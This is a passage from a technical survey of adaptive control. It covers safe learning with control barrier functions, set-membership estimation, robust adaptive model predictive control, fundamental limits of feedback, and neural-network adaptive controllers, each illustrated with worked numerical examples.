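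They also flew a real 35-gram Crazyflie drone 15 times. The controller initially overestimated how much acceleration the motors would produce (13.5 instead of the measured 12.26), so the drone sank after the start. The estimate converged after about 0.55 seconds, and the drone regained its height and reached the goal in every run.

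## Can a system stay within safety limits while it learns?

As the first section noted, a stability proof doesn't guarantee that a plant stays within its safety limits. Other methods keep the plant within fixed limits from the start of learning, but they require the designer to know more in advance than classical adaptive control does.

### A stable controller can still hit the wall

Take a small robot that moves along a line in a steady wind:

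dx/dt = p + u

Here x is the robot's position, p is the unknown speed at which the wind pushes it, and u is the speed its motors add. A wall stands at x = 1, and the designer wants the robot to wait at x = 0.9.

A standard adaptive controller for this is u = −2(x − 0.9) − p̂, with the update dp̂/dt = g·(x − 0.9). By the Lyapunov argument from the third section, x converges to 0.9 for any constant wind and any positive g. But if the robot starts at 0.9 with p̂ = 0, g = 1 and a true p of 1, the wind pushes it forward while p̂ is still too small to cancel the wind. Without the wall, x would peak at 1.27 after one second, so the robot hits the wall even though the controller meets every condition of the stability theorem.

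The same Lyapunov function shows that x − 0.9 never exceeds the initial error in p̂ divided by √g. A designer who knows that this error is at most 1 could choose g = 100 to ensure that the robot stops short of the wall. This guarantee requires fast adaptation and a bound on p, but the stability theorem requires neither. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, explain that stability results describe the state and the parameter error jointly. The state may therefore grow large before it settles, as long as the parameter error shrinks.

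### Barrier functions

Let h = 1 − x be the robot's distance from the wall. The safe set contains all states with h ≥ 0. A set is forward invariant if every path that starts in it stays in it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the field, defines safety as forward invariance of the safe set.

One way to make the safe set forward invariant is to stop h from falling once it reaches zero, but a controller that reacts only at the wall has to brake abruptly. Control barrier functions spread the braking out with the condition

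dh/dt ≥ −α·h

for some positive constant α. The margin may shrink, but no faster than e^(−αt), so it never drops below zero. With α = 2, the robot may approach the wall at a speed of 1 when it is 0.5 away, but only at 0.2 when it is 0.1 away. The function h is a control barrier function if some available input meets the condition at every state in the safe set.

For the robot, dh/dt = −(p + u), so the condition becomes u ≤ 2(1 − x) − p. If the designer knows only that p is at most P, the safe rule is

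u ≤ 2(1 − x) − P

A safety filter enforces such a rule on top of another controller. In Taylor and Ames's method, that controller proposes an input, and the filter replaces it with the nearest input that meets the condition. For the robot, the filter applies the proposed u or the limit, whichever is smaller. The proposing controller can be badly tuned or still learning without endangering the robot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the use of control barrier functions on a full-size jet, the VISTA F-16.

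The rule above assumes that the controller reacts continuously. If P and p are both 1 and the robot is at 0.5, the rule allows u = 0. If a computer updates u only once a second, the wind would then carry the robot to 1.5 before the next update. Controllers that act in steps need a different condition, and *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) develops one for plants with both disturbances and unknown parameters.

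### How learning wins back performance

If the robot always applies the largest input the rule allows, it settles at

x = 1 − (P − p)/2

When the wind p equals P, the largest value the designer allowed for, the robot approaches the wall without crossing it. But if P = 1 and there is no wind, the robot can settle no higher than 0.5. If later data lower P to 0.2, it can reach 0.9. The robot is safe throughout because p never exceeds P, and learning only lets it use more of the space.

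The controller can lower P through set-membership estimation, which keeps every parameter value consistent with the data and a known bound on the errors. Suppose the controller measures the robot's speed to within 0.1, subtracts u, and gets 0.1. Then p must be between 0 and 0.2. If the next result is −0.05, p must also be between −0.15 and 0.05, which leaves only the range from 0 to 0.05. Each measurement can narrow the range but never widen it. But a thousand identical measurements narrow it no more than one does, whereas someone averaging them would count them as strong evidence.

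The error bound has to be right. Suppose the true p is 0.5, but one measurement is off by 0.3 and gives 0.2. The controller calculates that p is at most 0.3, and the rule would let the robot settle at 1.1, beyond the wall. A later, accurate measurement would give a range of 0.4 to 0.6. This doesn't overlap with the earlier range of 0.1 to 0.3, so an assumption must be false, but the robot may already have hit the wall.

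The method also assumes that p is constant. If the controller has cut P to 0.2 and the wind then rises to 1, the rule would let x settle at 1.4. A designer who knows how fast p can change can widen the range a little at every step, although this reduces performance somewhat.

*Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) also allows the effect of the input to be uncertain. Suppose the motors add b·u instead of u, with b between 0.5 and 2. With P = 1, a robot at the wall must apply u = −2 or lower in case b is 0.5. At x = 0 it may apply at most u = 0.5 in case b is 2. If the designer knew that b = 1, these limits would be −1 and 1. Cohen and colleagues use data integrated over time to shrink the range of possible parameters, and they prove that the plant stays stable and safe during learning.

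### Can the estimate replace the worst case?

Taylor and Ames tried to carry the Lyapunov approach over to safety directly. Their controller uses the current estimate p̂ instead of the worst case P. The proof tracks the margin minus a penalty for the parameter error,

h − (p − p̂)²/(2γ)

where γ is the adaptation gain. If this quantity starts at or above zero and never falls, h can't become negative.

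For the robot, this gives the rule u ≤ −p̂ and the update dp̂/dt = γ. If the initial parameter error is at most 1 and the robot starts at x = 0, the gain γ must be at least 0.5. If γ = 0.5, p = 1, p̂ starts at zero and the input is always the largest allowed, the robot touches the wall after two seconds and then turns back. A lower gain would let it hit the wall.

The drawback is that p̂ keeps rising after it reaches the correct value, which forces the robot to retreat faster and faster. The update doesn't use measurements of the robot's motion, so it protects the robot without estimating the wind accurately.

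Taylor and Ames prove that the gentler condition dh/dt ≥ −α·h does not guarantee safety when it is enforced using p̂. For the same plant with limits at both −1 and 1, they construct a controller that meets this condition for the estimated plant, yet the state oscillates and repeatedly leaves the safe set. They instead use a modified barrier function that turns off the restriction and the adaptation when the plant is far from the limit. But *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) shows that this can make the input switch rapidly between zero and −p̂ on a plant like the robot.

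Lopez and colleagues keep the gentler condition but add a buffer for the largest possible parameter error, ϑ:

estimated dh/dt ≥ −α·(h − ϑ²/(2γ))

With ϑ = 1 and γ = 5, the buffer is 0.1, so the rule treats 0.9 as the limit. If the robot starts at x = 0.9 with p̂ = 0 and p = 1, it moves into the buffer, but p̂ rises quickly and x peaks at about 0.98. Lopez and colleagues state that the smaller set, x ≤ 0.9, is forward invariant. This run is a counterexample, and their proof supports only the original limit, x ≤ 1, which is the one that matters for safety.

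The buffer prevents the rapid switching but doesn't remove the excess caution. The update still only raises p̂, so a designer who caps p̂ at P ends up with a rule at least as strict as the worst-case one. The performance gain comes from set-membership estimation, which lowers both P and ϑ.

Lopez and colleagues simulated an aircraft flying a half loop with two unknown aerodynamic parameters and a pitch-rate limit of 50 degrees per second. The buffered controller alone was about as cautious as the modified version of Taylor and Ames's controller. Adding set-membership estimation cut the ranges of possible values for the two parameters by 63% and 90.5%, which let the aircraft fly closer to the limit, reaching 97.9% of the allowed pitch rate. In a different maneuver that provided less varied data, the ranges shrank by only 16.5% and 77.3%. The simulation had no external disturbances.

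They also advise pausing the tracking controller's adaptation whenever the safety rule restricts the controller. Otherwise, the tracking error caused by the restriction would keep pushing the controller's estimates in the wrong direction.

### Computing how much the controller has learned

Dorsey, Garg and Goel (2026), in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters*, keep a single estimate and calculate a bound β on its error. With their update rule, the squared parameter error falls by exactly 2Γ times the accumulated squared prediction error, where Γ is the adaptation gain. If the initial parameter error is at most β₀, then at any later time

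β² = β₀² − 2Γ × (the integral of the squared prediction error)

The controller can calculate everything on the right. For the robot, the rule would use p̂ + β in place of P, and β never increases.

If β₀ overstates the initial error, this formula keeps β above zero even if the estimate becomes perfect. For example, if β₀ = 1 but the initial error is 0.6, β can never fall below √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. Dorsey and colleagues avoid this limit by accumulating data. Once the data cover every parameter, they determine the remaining error exactly. The calculation assumes no noise, and the simulations used a β₀ exactly equal to the true initial error, which favors the method.

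### Faster adaptation near the limit

*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026) uses the parameter estimate without any worst-case buffer. The design combines the tracking objective, the parameter error and a barrier term in one energy function. The barrier term goes to infinity as the margin h goes to zero.

For the robot, the barrier term adds Γ/(h·(1 + h)) to dp̂/dt, where h is the distance from the wall. With Γ = 1, this is about 1.3 at h = 0.5, 9 at h = 0.1 and 99 at h = 0.01, so the estimate becomes conservative very quickly near the wall. Another term in the update uses the prediction error, so this controller also learns from how the plant moves.

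The safety proof is by contradiction. If the plant reached the limit, the energy would have to become infinite in finite time. But Kamaldar shows that the energy can rise only at a bounded rate. The proof doesn't require persistent excitation, and it holds for any bounded error in the measured rate of change of the state.

Kamaldar compared this controller with a robust one in simulation. In the cruise-control test, a car with unknown rolling resistance and air drag had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead.

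| Controller | Smallest margin | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, fixed worst case | 2.81 m | 6.27 m |
| Composite adaptive | 0.17 m | 0.53 m |

The estimates never reached the true values, because the car's nearly constant speed didn't provide enough excitation, but the car stayed within the limit anyway. In another test, a robot going around an obstacle arrived in 7.4 seconds instead of 8.4. A simulated drone flew through a 0.4-meter gap in a crosswind, where the robust controller failed.

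These results show the drawback of planning for a fixed worst case, but not whether the composite method beats set-membership estimation, because the robust controller never updated its worst case. A margin of 0.17 meters is small for a real car, and Kamaldar's model has no disturbances beyond the unknown parameters. The proof that a safe input always exists assumes the actuators have no limits, although the simulated actuators did.

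Satharasi and colleagues also use a quantity that becomes infinite at the limit, but they add it to the plant's state. For the robot it could be 1/(1 − x), which is 10 at x = 0.9 and 100 at x = 0.99. If this extra state stays bounded, the robot hasn't reached the wall, so standard tools for proving stability can also prove safety. They chose this approach partly because a safety filter can interfere with the controller it overrides, for example by creating new resting points where the plant stops instead of at its goal.

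### Planning with a shrinking set

Robust adaptive model predictive control surrounds each plan with a tube of possible paths, as the planner by Srinivasan and colleagues in the previous section does. It uses set-membership estimation to narrow the tube as data arrive. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) traces this combination of tubes and set-membership estimation back to 2014.

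The effect is easy to calculate for the plant x(t+1) = α·x(t) + u(t) + d(t), with disturbances of at most 0.1 and a limit at x = 2. Suppose the estimate of α is off by at most η, and feedback halves any deviation from the intended path when the estimate is correct. If the intended position is z and the tube has half-width s, the half-width at the next step is

(0.5 + η)·s + η·z + 0.1

The uncertainty η appears twice because it weakens the feedback and makes the prediction of the intended path less accurate. If the planner wants to hold the plant at a constant z, the highest value that keeps the whole tube below 2 is as follows:

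| Uncertainty η | Tube half-width | Highest intended position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Learning α therefore recovers most of the lost space, but the disturbance always takes up 0.2.

In *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019), Köhler, Andina and colleagues check that each plan stays within the limits for the whole set of possible parameters, but use a single best estimate to predict how well the plan would perform. A poor estimate can then make a plan inefficient but not unsafe. Storing the exact set would take more and more computation, because each measurement can add new edges to it. They therefore enclose it in a box of fixed shape, which they update using only recent measurements and the previous box. They prove that the box always contains the true parameters and never grows. The box may be larger than the exact set,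 so the controller gives up some performance for faster computation.

A planner must also avoid states from which no safe plan exists. Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet (2019), in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control*, prove that their controller is recursively feasible, meaning that if it can find a safe plan at the start, it can find one at every later step. They also discuss how to balance good tracking against inputs that provide informative data, a version of the dual control problem.

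A predictive safety filter uses the same kind of planning to decide when to override a learning controller. When the learning controller proposes an input, the filter looks for a backup plan that could follow it. The backup plan must respect every limit for all parameters in the current set and end where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. If the filter finds such a plan, it applies the proposed input and stores the plan. Otherwise, it continues with the backup plan from the previous step. That plan is still valid because the filter made it for every parameter in the set at that time, and the set has only shrunk since.

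A predictive filter can account for limited braking power many steps ahead, while the barrier rule uses only the current rate of change. But the filter needs more computation because it must solve a planning problem at each step.

### Probabilities instead of worst cases

A worst-case guarantee requires a largest possible parameter value, which may not exist. Suppose the wind speed p follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. No finite bound P covers every possible wind speed, but P = 0.26 covers 90% of the distribution and P = 0.62 covers 99.9%. With no wind, the robot could settle at 0.87 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A probabilistic guarantee can also exclude unlikely combinations, such as several parameters taking their worst values at once.

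Vahs, Choi and colleagues (2026) build a planner on this principle in *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters*. MPPI, or model predictive path integral control, tries many random input sequences in simulation and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower costs. Their version represents uncertainty about the parameters as a collection of possible values, which it adjusts as measurements arrive.

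To check a plan for 90% safety, the planner draws at least nine parameter values from its belief and simulates the plan with each. It accepts the plan if no simulation breaks a limit. With nine draws, the true parameter amounts to a tenth draw from the same distribution, so the chance that it gives a worse result than all the others is at most one in ten. By the same reasoning, 99% safety requires at least 99 draws.

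The planner also keeps a backup plan that maximizes the safety margin regardless of the task. If the main plan fails the check, the planner uses the backup.

Vahs and colleagues tested this in 100 simulations of a drone whose mass and moment of inertia could each be up to 50% above or below the nominal values:

| Controller | Runs without a violation | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| MPPI with nominal parameters | 10 | 0.16 |
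| Robust MPPI without learning | 74 | 0.41 |
| Learning planner with Gaussian process regression | 78 | 0.38 |
| Parameter-Robust MPPI | 100 | 0.17 |
| MPPI with the true parameters | 100 | 0.15 |

The robust controller did badly because it couldn't stabilize the drone over such a wide range of parameters, which suggests that a cautious controller that doesn't learn can be unsafe. The backup plan mattered most when the drone could detect obstacles only from within 40 cm. In that test, 95 runs were safe with it and 86 without it.

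They then flew a real 41-gram drone with a 23-gram weight hanging from a cable. They gave the planner only a range for the cable's length, 30 to 90 cm, and the true length was 52 cm. The drone followed a square course around three obstacles without collisions. On the first lap it avoided the tight passages. As the planner's estimates improved, the drone started to fly under one obstacle and later over another.

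The hardware test also shows that leaving a term out of the model can distort the parameter estimates. When the planner's model omitted the damping of the weight's swing, the smaller swings led it to overestimate the cable's length. The drone then kept too far from the obstacles and never took the shortcuts. A different omission could have made the drone less cautious instead.

The stated probability depends on the belief being correct. Vahs and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set of samples may misrepresent the uncertainty, so the real chance of a violation may be higher than 10%. Their planner also chooses and checks each plan with the same samples, so a plan that suits those values may be less safe for the true one. A final check with new samples would reduce this problem.

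The guarantee also covers only one plan at a time. If ten consecutive plans each had an independent 10% chance of failure, the chance of completing all ten safely would be 35%. The drone did much better because it kept replanning and learning. But 100 safe runs out of 100 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. That rate may be acceptable for a small indoor drone but not for a passenger aircraft. A worst-case guarantee doesn't weaken with each new plan, but it doesn't hold if a parameter or disturbance is larger than the designer assumed.

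### What the designer has to know first

All of these methods need a valid description of the uncertainty before learning starts. If p could be any number, the wind could carry the robot into the wall before the first measurement. A bound on the parameters that is too tight can void the guarantee, so Kamaldar recommends a conservative one, although a bound that is too loose reduces performance. Probabilistic methods similarly need a belief that gives the true parameters a realistic probability.

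The designer also has to know the form of the equations. Using data to narrow the range of p doesn't protect the robot from a sideways push that the model leaves out. For a drone, thrust changes the velocity first and the position only later, so a margin based on position alone isn't enough. Kamaldar's drone example adds velocity to the barrier function, which makes the drone brake earlier when it is moving fast.

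The plant must usually start in a safe state with enough control authority to stay there. At the wall, the robot needs u = −P. If P = 1 and its motors can provide only −0.5, no available input satisfies the rule when the robot is less than 0.25 from the wall. The controller may avoid this problem if it learns that the wind is weaker before the robot gets that close. Köhler and colleagues' method also needs a feedback gain that stabilizes the plant for every parameter in the initial set. Such a gain may not exist for an unstable plant with very uncertain parameters.

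Dorsey and colleagues drop the requirement that the plant start inside the safe set. Their rule brings a plant that starts outside the set into it within a time that the designer can calculate without knowing the parameters. In one simulation, the calculated maximum was 2.3 seconds, and the plant recovered in about 0.5 seconds. Uncertainty about the parameters affects only how much control effort the recovery takes. But they assume that the actuators can always provide this effort, and the demand is highest at the start, when the controller has learned the least.

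## What can no adaptive controller do?

The safe-learning methods above need a lot of prior knowledge. A better method might need less, but some limits apply to every possible controller because they come from how much a controller can learn from its measurements, and when. Each limit depends on its own assumptions and can disappear if those assumptions change.

### When the plant outruns the estimate

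In 1997 the control theorist Lei Guo studied a plant of the form

y(t+1) = θ·y(t)^b + u(t) + w(t+1)

where θ is unknown, w is random noise and the designer knows the power b. The obvious controller estimates θ by least squares and cancels the first term. According to Guo's later survey, *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, this works for any b below 4. If b is 4 or more, every controller has some chance of failing, with the output growing faster than exponentially.

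A rough calculation shows where the 4 comes from. If the noise has size 1, a measurement taken at output y(t−1) leaves an error in θ of about 1/y(t−1)^b. The plant then multiplies that error by y(t)^b, so the next output is about (y(t)/y(t−1))^b. Suppose noise has pushed the output to 10 and then to 100:

| Power b | Next three outputs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000, then 1,000, then 1 |
| 4 | 10⁴, then 10⁸, then 10¹⁶ |
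| 5 | 10⁵, then 10¹⁵, then 10⁵⁰ |

The estimate of θ improves at every step in all three cases, but not fast enough when b = 4 or 5.

More unknown parameters lower the limit. A controller can handle θ·y³ when it is the only term with an unknown coefficient, but Guo's criterion for several parameters shows that no controller can keep the mean square output bounded if the plant contains θ₁·y³ + θ₂·y² with both coefficients unknown.

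The impossibility result depends on both the noise and the discrete time steps. Without noise, one measurement gives θ exactly. In continuous time, the fixed rule u = −x⁷ keeps the plant dx/dt = θ·x⁵ + u bounded for any θ, even with a bounded disturbance, because x⁷ outgrows θ·x⁵ when |x| is large. This rule fails for a controller that acts in steps, because it would overshoot before it could correct itself.

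### When the designer doesn't know the equations

Xie and Guo (2000) asked what feedback can do if the designer doesn't even know the form of the plant:

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

Here f is an unknown function and the disturbance w is bounded. The uncertainty is measured by L, the steepest slope f can have, ignoring jumps of limited size. If L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, a single controller stabilizes every such plant. At or above that value, for every controller there is some f that makes the output unbounded.

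The successful controller finds the past output closest to the current one and assumes that f has the same value there. It then aims for the middle of the range that the output has covered so far. Suppose that range is 2 wide and the latest output extended it by 1, so the nearest earlier output is 1 away. With L = 3, the assumed value of f can be wrong by as much as 3. The middle is only 1 from either end, so the next output can land 2 outside the range, widening it to 4. The same argument gives widths of 8, 16 and so on. With L = 2, the range can grow to 3 and then 3.5, but the output after that must land inside it. Solving the general recursion shows that the range can keep growing forever once L reaches 3/2 + √2.

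A plant with a steep slope can be easy to control if the designer knows the form of its equations, because measurements at one output are then useful at another. For example, the plant y(t+1) = 10·y(t) + u(t) has a slope of 10, but if the designer knows that it is linear, one estimate of the slope applies everywhere.

In *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability* (2026), Zhaobo Liu extends the result to plants with several state variables. The limit is at least 1.4 for two variables, below 1.141 for 100, and below 1.02 for 1,000. Without control, the state stays bounded if the slope is less than 1, so with 1,000 variables feedback raises the limit by less than 2%. A state with many components can keep moving to places far from everywhere it has been, where old measurements help little.

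A controller can handle more uncertainty if it acts more often. Guo considers the plant dx/dt = f(x) + u, where the size of f(x) is at most L·|x| plus a constant, and the controller measures and acts every h seconds. No controller works if L·h is above 7.53, but some controller works if L·h is below about 1.39. For L = 10 per second, acting once a second is too slow, while acting every 0.13 seconds is fast enough.

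Random jumps in a parameter create a similar limit. In the plant x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) plus noise, let a switch between two values, a distance d apart, with probability p at each step. Even if the controller has worked out the latest value of a, it must choose u before it knows whether a will switch. The best guess of a leaves a variance of d²p(1 − p), and at each step this uncertainty multiplies the mean square state by that amount. Guo's condition for stability is d²p(1 − p) < 1. With p = 0.1, d can be at most about 3.3.

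### When the direction of the input is unknown

In the third section, reversing an actuator's wiring sent the state to infinity within a second. According to *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020), Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilize every plant in a standard linear class without knowing the input's direction. Roger Nussbaum disproved this in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983).

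Take the plant dx/dt = x + b·u, where b is either 1 or −1. A controller of Nussbaum's type is

u = k²·cos(k)·x, with dk/dt = x²

This uses one of the functions given in *Funnel control* (2023). As k rises, the cosine changes sign, so the controller pushes one way and then the other, harder each time. Starting from x = 1 and k = 0, the equations combine into

x² = 1 + 2k + 2b·(k²·sin k + 2k·cos k − 2·sin k)

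The expression in brackets swings between ever larger positive and negative values. If k kept rising, the right-hand side would eventually become negative for either value of b. Since x² can't be negative, k has to stop rising before that, so x goes to zero.

| Direction b | Largest x | Largest size of u | Final k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| −1 | 7.1 | 141 | 6.1 |

For comparison, the third section's controller, which was given the direction, reached x = 1.41 with an input of at most 2.1. Brogliato (1992) called the transients of such schemes "quite violent." *Novel Nussbaum-Type Function based Safe Adaptive Distributed Consensus Control* (2022) limits the gain and instead lengthens the time spent pushing in each direction, to avoid sudden large inputs early on.

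If the designer knows the rest of the plant well, a small test input can reveal the direction, as in the seventh section. Nussbaum's method works without that knowledge, but its transients can be far larger.

### The price of starting without a stabilizing controller

The square-root regret bounds in the seventh section mostly assume that the designer supplies a stabilizing controller. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, worked out what it costs to start without one. Their hard case looks easy:

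x(t+1) = A·x(t) + u(t)

The system has no noise, and the controller measures every state variable and can change each one directly. If A were known, the input u = −A·x would bring the state to zero in one step.

Chen and Hazan choose A at random. At each step, the controller learns how A acts on one direction, that of the current state, but a plant with d states has d independent directions. The controller can't predict what A does in directions it hasn't tested, so it can't cancel the effect. With their choice of A, the squared length of this unpredictable part of the state at least doubles at every step, with high probability. The total cost therefore reaches at least 2^(d/8 − 1) within d/8 steps. For 800 states, that is about 6 × 10²⁹ in 100 steps.

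They also give an algorithm that learns a stabilizing controller by applying very large test inputs. Its start-up cost is also exponential, and its regret afterwards grows like √T for quadratic costs. The start-up cost doesn't grow with the length of the run, so it can be absorbed into the constant in a bound for a fixed plant. This is why the pulse-based method in the seventh section can find a stabilizing controller at a cost of only about log T.

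Stability is still possible. *Robust Model-Free Learning and Control without Prior Knowledge* (Ho and Doyle, 2020) describes a controller for the same kind of plant that keeps all signals bounded for any A and any bounded disturbance. The controller writes the current state as a combination of earlier states, then combines the earlier inputs and responses in the same proportions to work out what to cancel. But the bound depends on the unknown A, so the designer can't calculate it in advance.

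Learning can also take exponentially many measurements, even if the plant isn't explosive. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) uses a chain of n states in which the input acts only on the last one. Each state passes a fraction μ of its value to the one before it, and the first state never settles by itself. The sign of the link into the first state is unknown, and a feedback gain that stabilizes the plant with one sign fails with the other. To learn the sign, the controller has to detect the input's effect on the first state, which is tiny because the signal shrinks along the chain.

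When μ = 0.5 and the input and noise each have average power 1, the lower bound from Tsiamis and colleagues for a 95% chance of success is about 240 measurements for 5 states, 250,000 for 10 and 260 billion for 20. They also prove that the number of measurements needed grows at most exponentially with the length of the chain between the input and the most remote state, provided that every link has some minimum strength. A large plant with short chains is therefore easy to learn.

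In this example, noise enters only the first state, so it doesn't help reveal the rest of the chain. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, showed that exponential difficulty remains when noise excites every state. They construct two almost identical plants and show that no single linear feedback gain can stabilize both, so an estimate that is very accurate by ordinary standards may still not be accurate enough to choose a controller. In one 10-state case, the plants differ by 0.002 in one coefficient, and telling them apart well enough for a 95% chance of success takes at least about a million measurements.

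### When evidence would come too late

Safety limits can make the problem worse by restricting experiments. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) analyzes controllers that must be safe under every initially plausible model and compares their performance with that of an oracle, a safe controller that knows the true model.

Consider a machine that earns a reward u at each step, where u is between 0 and 1, but heats up as it works. Its thermal headroom d, the margin left before it overheats, follows

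d(t+1) = d(t) − θ·u(t)²

and must never fall below zero. A healthy machine has θ = 0, so it can run at full power forever. A worn one has θ = 1. The headroom starts at 2, and the controller sees only θ·u plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The run lasts T = 10,000 steps, and the chance of overheating must be at most 1/T², or one in 100 million, for either type of machine.

As long as the machine might be worn, the sum of u² must stay at or below 2. Saligrama uses the term "commitment" for the first action that breaks such a limit. More generally, commitment is the first action after which no safe continuation exists under the alternative model. The controller must choose this action before seeing its result, so the evidence for it must come from earlier steps.

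Saligrama measures this evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the data are under the true model than under the alternative. The unit is the nat, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. An input u provides u²/2 nats. Since the sum of u² can't exceed 2 before the controller commits, it can collect at most 1 nat. To commit reliably on a healthy machine and almost never on a worn one, it needs about 2·ln(10,000) = 18.4 nats, a factor of 100 million.

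Waiting doesn't help. Smaller inputs use the headroom more slowly but also provide less evidence, so the total evidence is the same. With u = 0, the sensor shows only noise. Over a million steps, the controller would need 27.6 nats of evidence but could still collect only 1 nat.

### What the missing evidence costs

The safety rule lets the controller commit on a worn machine with probability at most η. If the data before commitment look nearly the same on both machines, the controller can't commit much more often on a healthy one. Let G be the reward that is available only after commitment, and I the evidence available before it. Saligrama's simpler bound is then

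regret ≥ G·(½·e^(−I) − η) − a small correction for unsafe runs

On a healthy machine, the oracle earns 10,000. A controller that never commits can earn at most √(10,000 × 2) ≈ 141, so G is about 9,859. With I = 1, the regret is at least 1,813.

The exact form of the theorem gives a much stronger bound here. The chance of commitment on a healthy machine is at most about 7%, so the regret is at least about 9,190. Even if the designer relaxed the extreme safety standard and accepted a 1% chance of overheating, the exact lower bound on regret would still be about 6,200.

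The regret in this example grows in proportion to T, whereas the regret of controllers that can experiment freely grows with the square root of T. Saligrama proves the same result for a linear plant with a quadratic cost, where the designer doesn't know which of two inputs uses up a hidden safety margin. The general theorem doesn't require linearity or Gaussian noise.

A better estimator can't overcome this limit, but a different machine or sensor can:

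- **Cooling.** If the machine regains 0.01 of headroom per step, the controller can collect 18.4 nats in about 3,500 steps without risking a worn machine.
- **A sensor that measures the headroom.** The controller can use half the headroom and then stop. The remaining headroom would be 1 on a worn machine and 2 on a healthy one, so every further measurement adds half a nat, and 37 are enough.

A controller may also be able to adapt partially when evidence is limited. Saligrama simulates a system in which one of eight components is faulty and the controller has only 36 steps to find it safely. The controller rules out components as evidence accumulates and divides its protective effort among the rest. This recovers 27.6% of the reward gap between a controller that protects all eight and an oracle that knows which one is faulty. On average, 3.6 components remain candidates at the deadline.

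### When a safe experiment can be repeated

Saligrama also proves a positive result. Suppose a vehicle starts at a distance of 1 from a wall, moving toward it at speed v, and brakes fully with an unknown deceleration θ between 0.5 and 1.5. Its reward is v, and after each stop it returns to its starting point and repeats the approach. The stopping distance is v²/(2θ), so the highest safe starting speed is √(2θ).

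The vehicle can begin at a speed of 1, which is safe even if θ is 0.5. Each stop gives a noisy measurement of θ without using up any safety margin, so the controller can keep collecting measurements indefinitely. It calculates a range that contains θ with high probability and chooses its speed as if θ were at the lower end. With Saligrama's settings and a true θ of 1, the range extends about 0.19 either side of the estimate after 100 stops and 0.06 after 1,000. If the estimate is accurate, the speed rises to about 1.27 and then 1.37, close to the limit of 1.41. Regret grows no faster than √(T·log T), and the chance of ever hitting the wall is at most 1/T².

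Certainty equivalence would be dangerous here because the average of the measurements overestimates θ half the time, and any overestimate makes the vehicle hit the wall. More data make the overshoot smaller, but the chance of overshooting on the next run stays at 50%. If the controller starts with one cautious run and then relies on the average, the chance of at least one collision by the eleventh run is 82%.

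The recovery theorem covers only one unknown parameter, which must be fixed. It also requires an experiment that is safe to repeat from the same starting condition and a known direction in which the design becomes more cautious. With several unknown parameters, one safe experiment may be informative about some of them and another about the rest, but there may be no safe controller that can run both. Even with enough evidence, a controller may have no safe way to move from its cautious behavior to the oracle's.

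## What changes when neural networks do the learning?

Most of the controllers so far require the designer to know the form of the plant's equations, but not all of the parameter values. But nobody has a simple formula for the force of a gusty wind on a tilting drone, or of wet sand on a robot's foot. A neural network can approximate such forces from data. How much of the stability theory still applies depends on which of the network's weights change while the plant is running.

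### Building an unknown function from known ones

Take the plant dx/dt = f(x) + u, where f is now an unknown function. The designer can approximate it with a sum of fixed functions, called basis functions, and adjustable weights:

f(x) ≈ w₁·φ₁(x) + w₂·φ₂(x) + … + wₙ·φₙ(x)

The basis functions could be bell curves centered at different values of x. Each unknown weight multiplies a number that the controller can compute, so this form is linear in the parameters, as the classical proofs require.

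With the reference model from the third section, the controller is u = −2x + 2r minus the estimate of f(x), and each weight follows dwᵢ/dt = g·e·φᵢ(x). The unknown weights again cancel out of the Lyapunov calculation, which leaves

dV/dt = −2e² + e·ε

where ε is the approximation error, the gap between f and the best possible sum. If ε never exceeds 0.1 in size, V can rise only while the tracking error is below 0.05, and the long-run root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. The proof therefore survives with a small residual error. The weights can still drift, because ε acts like the disturbances in the fifth section, so designers add leakage or projection.

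The bound on ε holds only in the region that the basis functions cover, and the controller learns only near states the plant has visited. With bell curves of the form e^(−(x−c)²), the weight of a curve centered 3 units from the current state changes about 8,000 times more slowly than the weight of a curve centered on it. Covering a large region also takes many weights when the plant has several states. With ten curves per state, one state needs ten weights and six states need a million.

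Annaswamy and Fradkov list early-1990s papers by Narendra and Parthasarathy and by Sanner and Slotine among the work that brought neural networks into adaptive control. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, note that the field long used mostly shallow or single-layer networks without pretraining.

### Why adapting every layer is harder

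In a deep network, the earlier layers compute the basis functions and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. If the designer freezes the earlier layers, the argument above still applies. If those layers adapt too, unknown weights multiply each other, so the output is no longer linear in the unknown weights.

*System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (Hart, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example, a network with the output w₁·w₀·x. Suppose both weights should be 2 but are estimated as 1. The output is then x instead of 4x, an error of 3x. The update rule uses the slope of the output with respect to each weight, and at the current estimates these slopes account for only 2x of the error. The remaining x enters dV/dt in the same way as ε. If both estimates were 1.9, the remainder would be only 0.01x.

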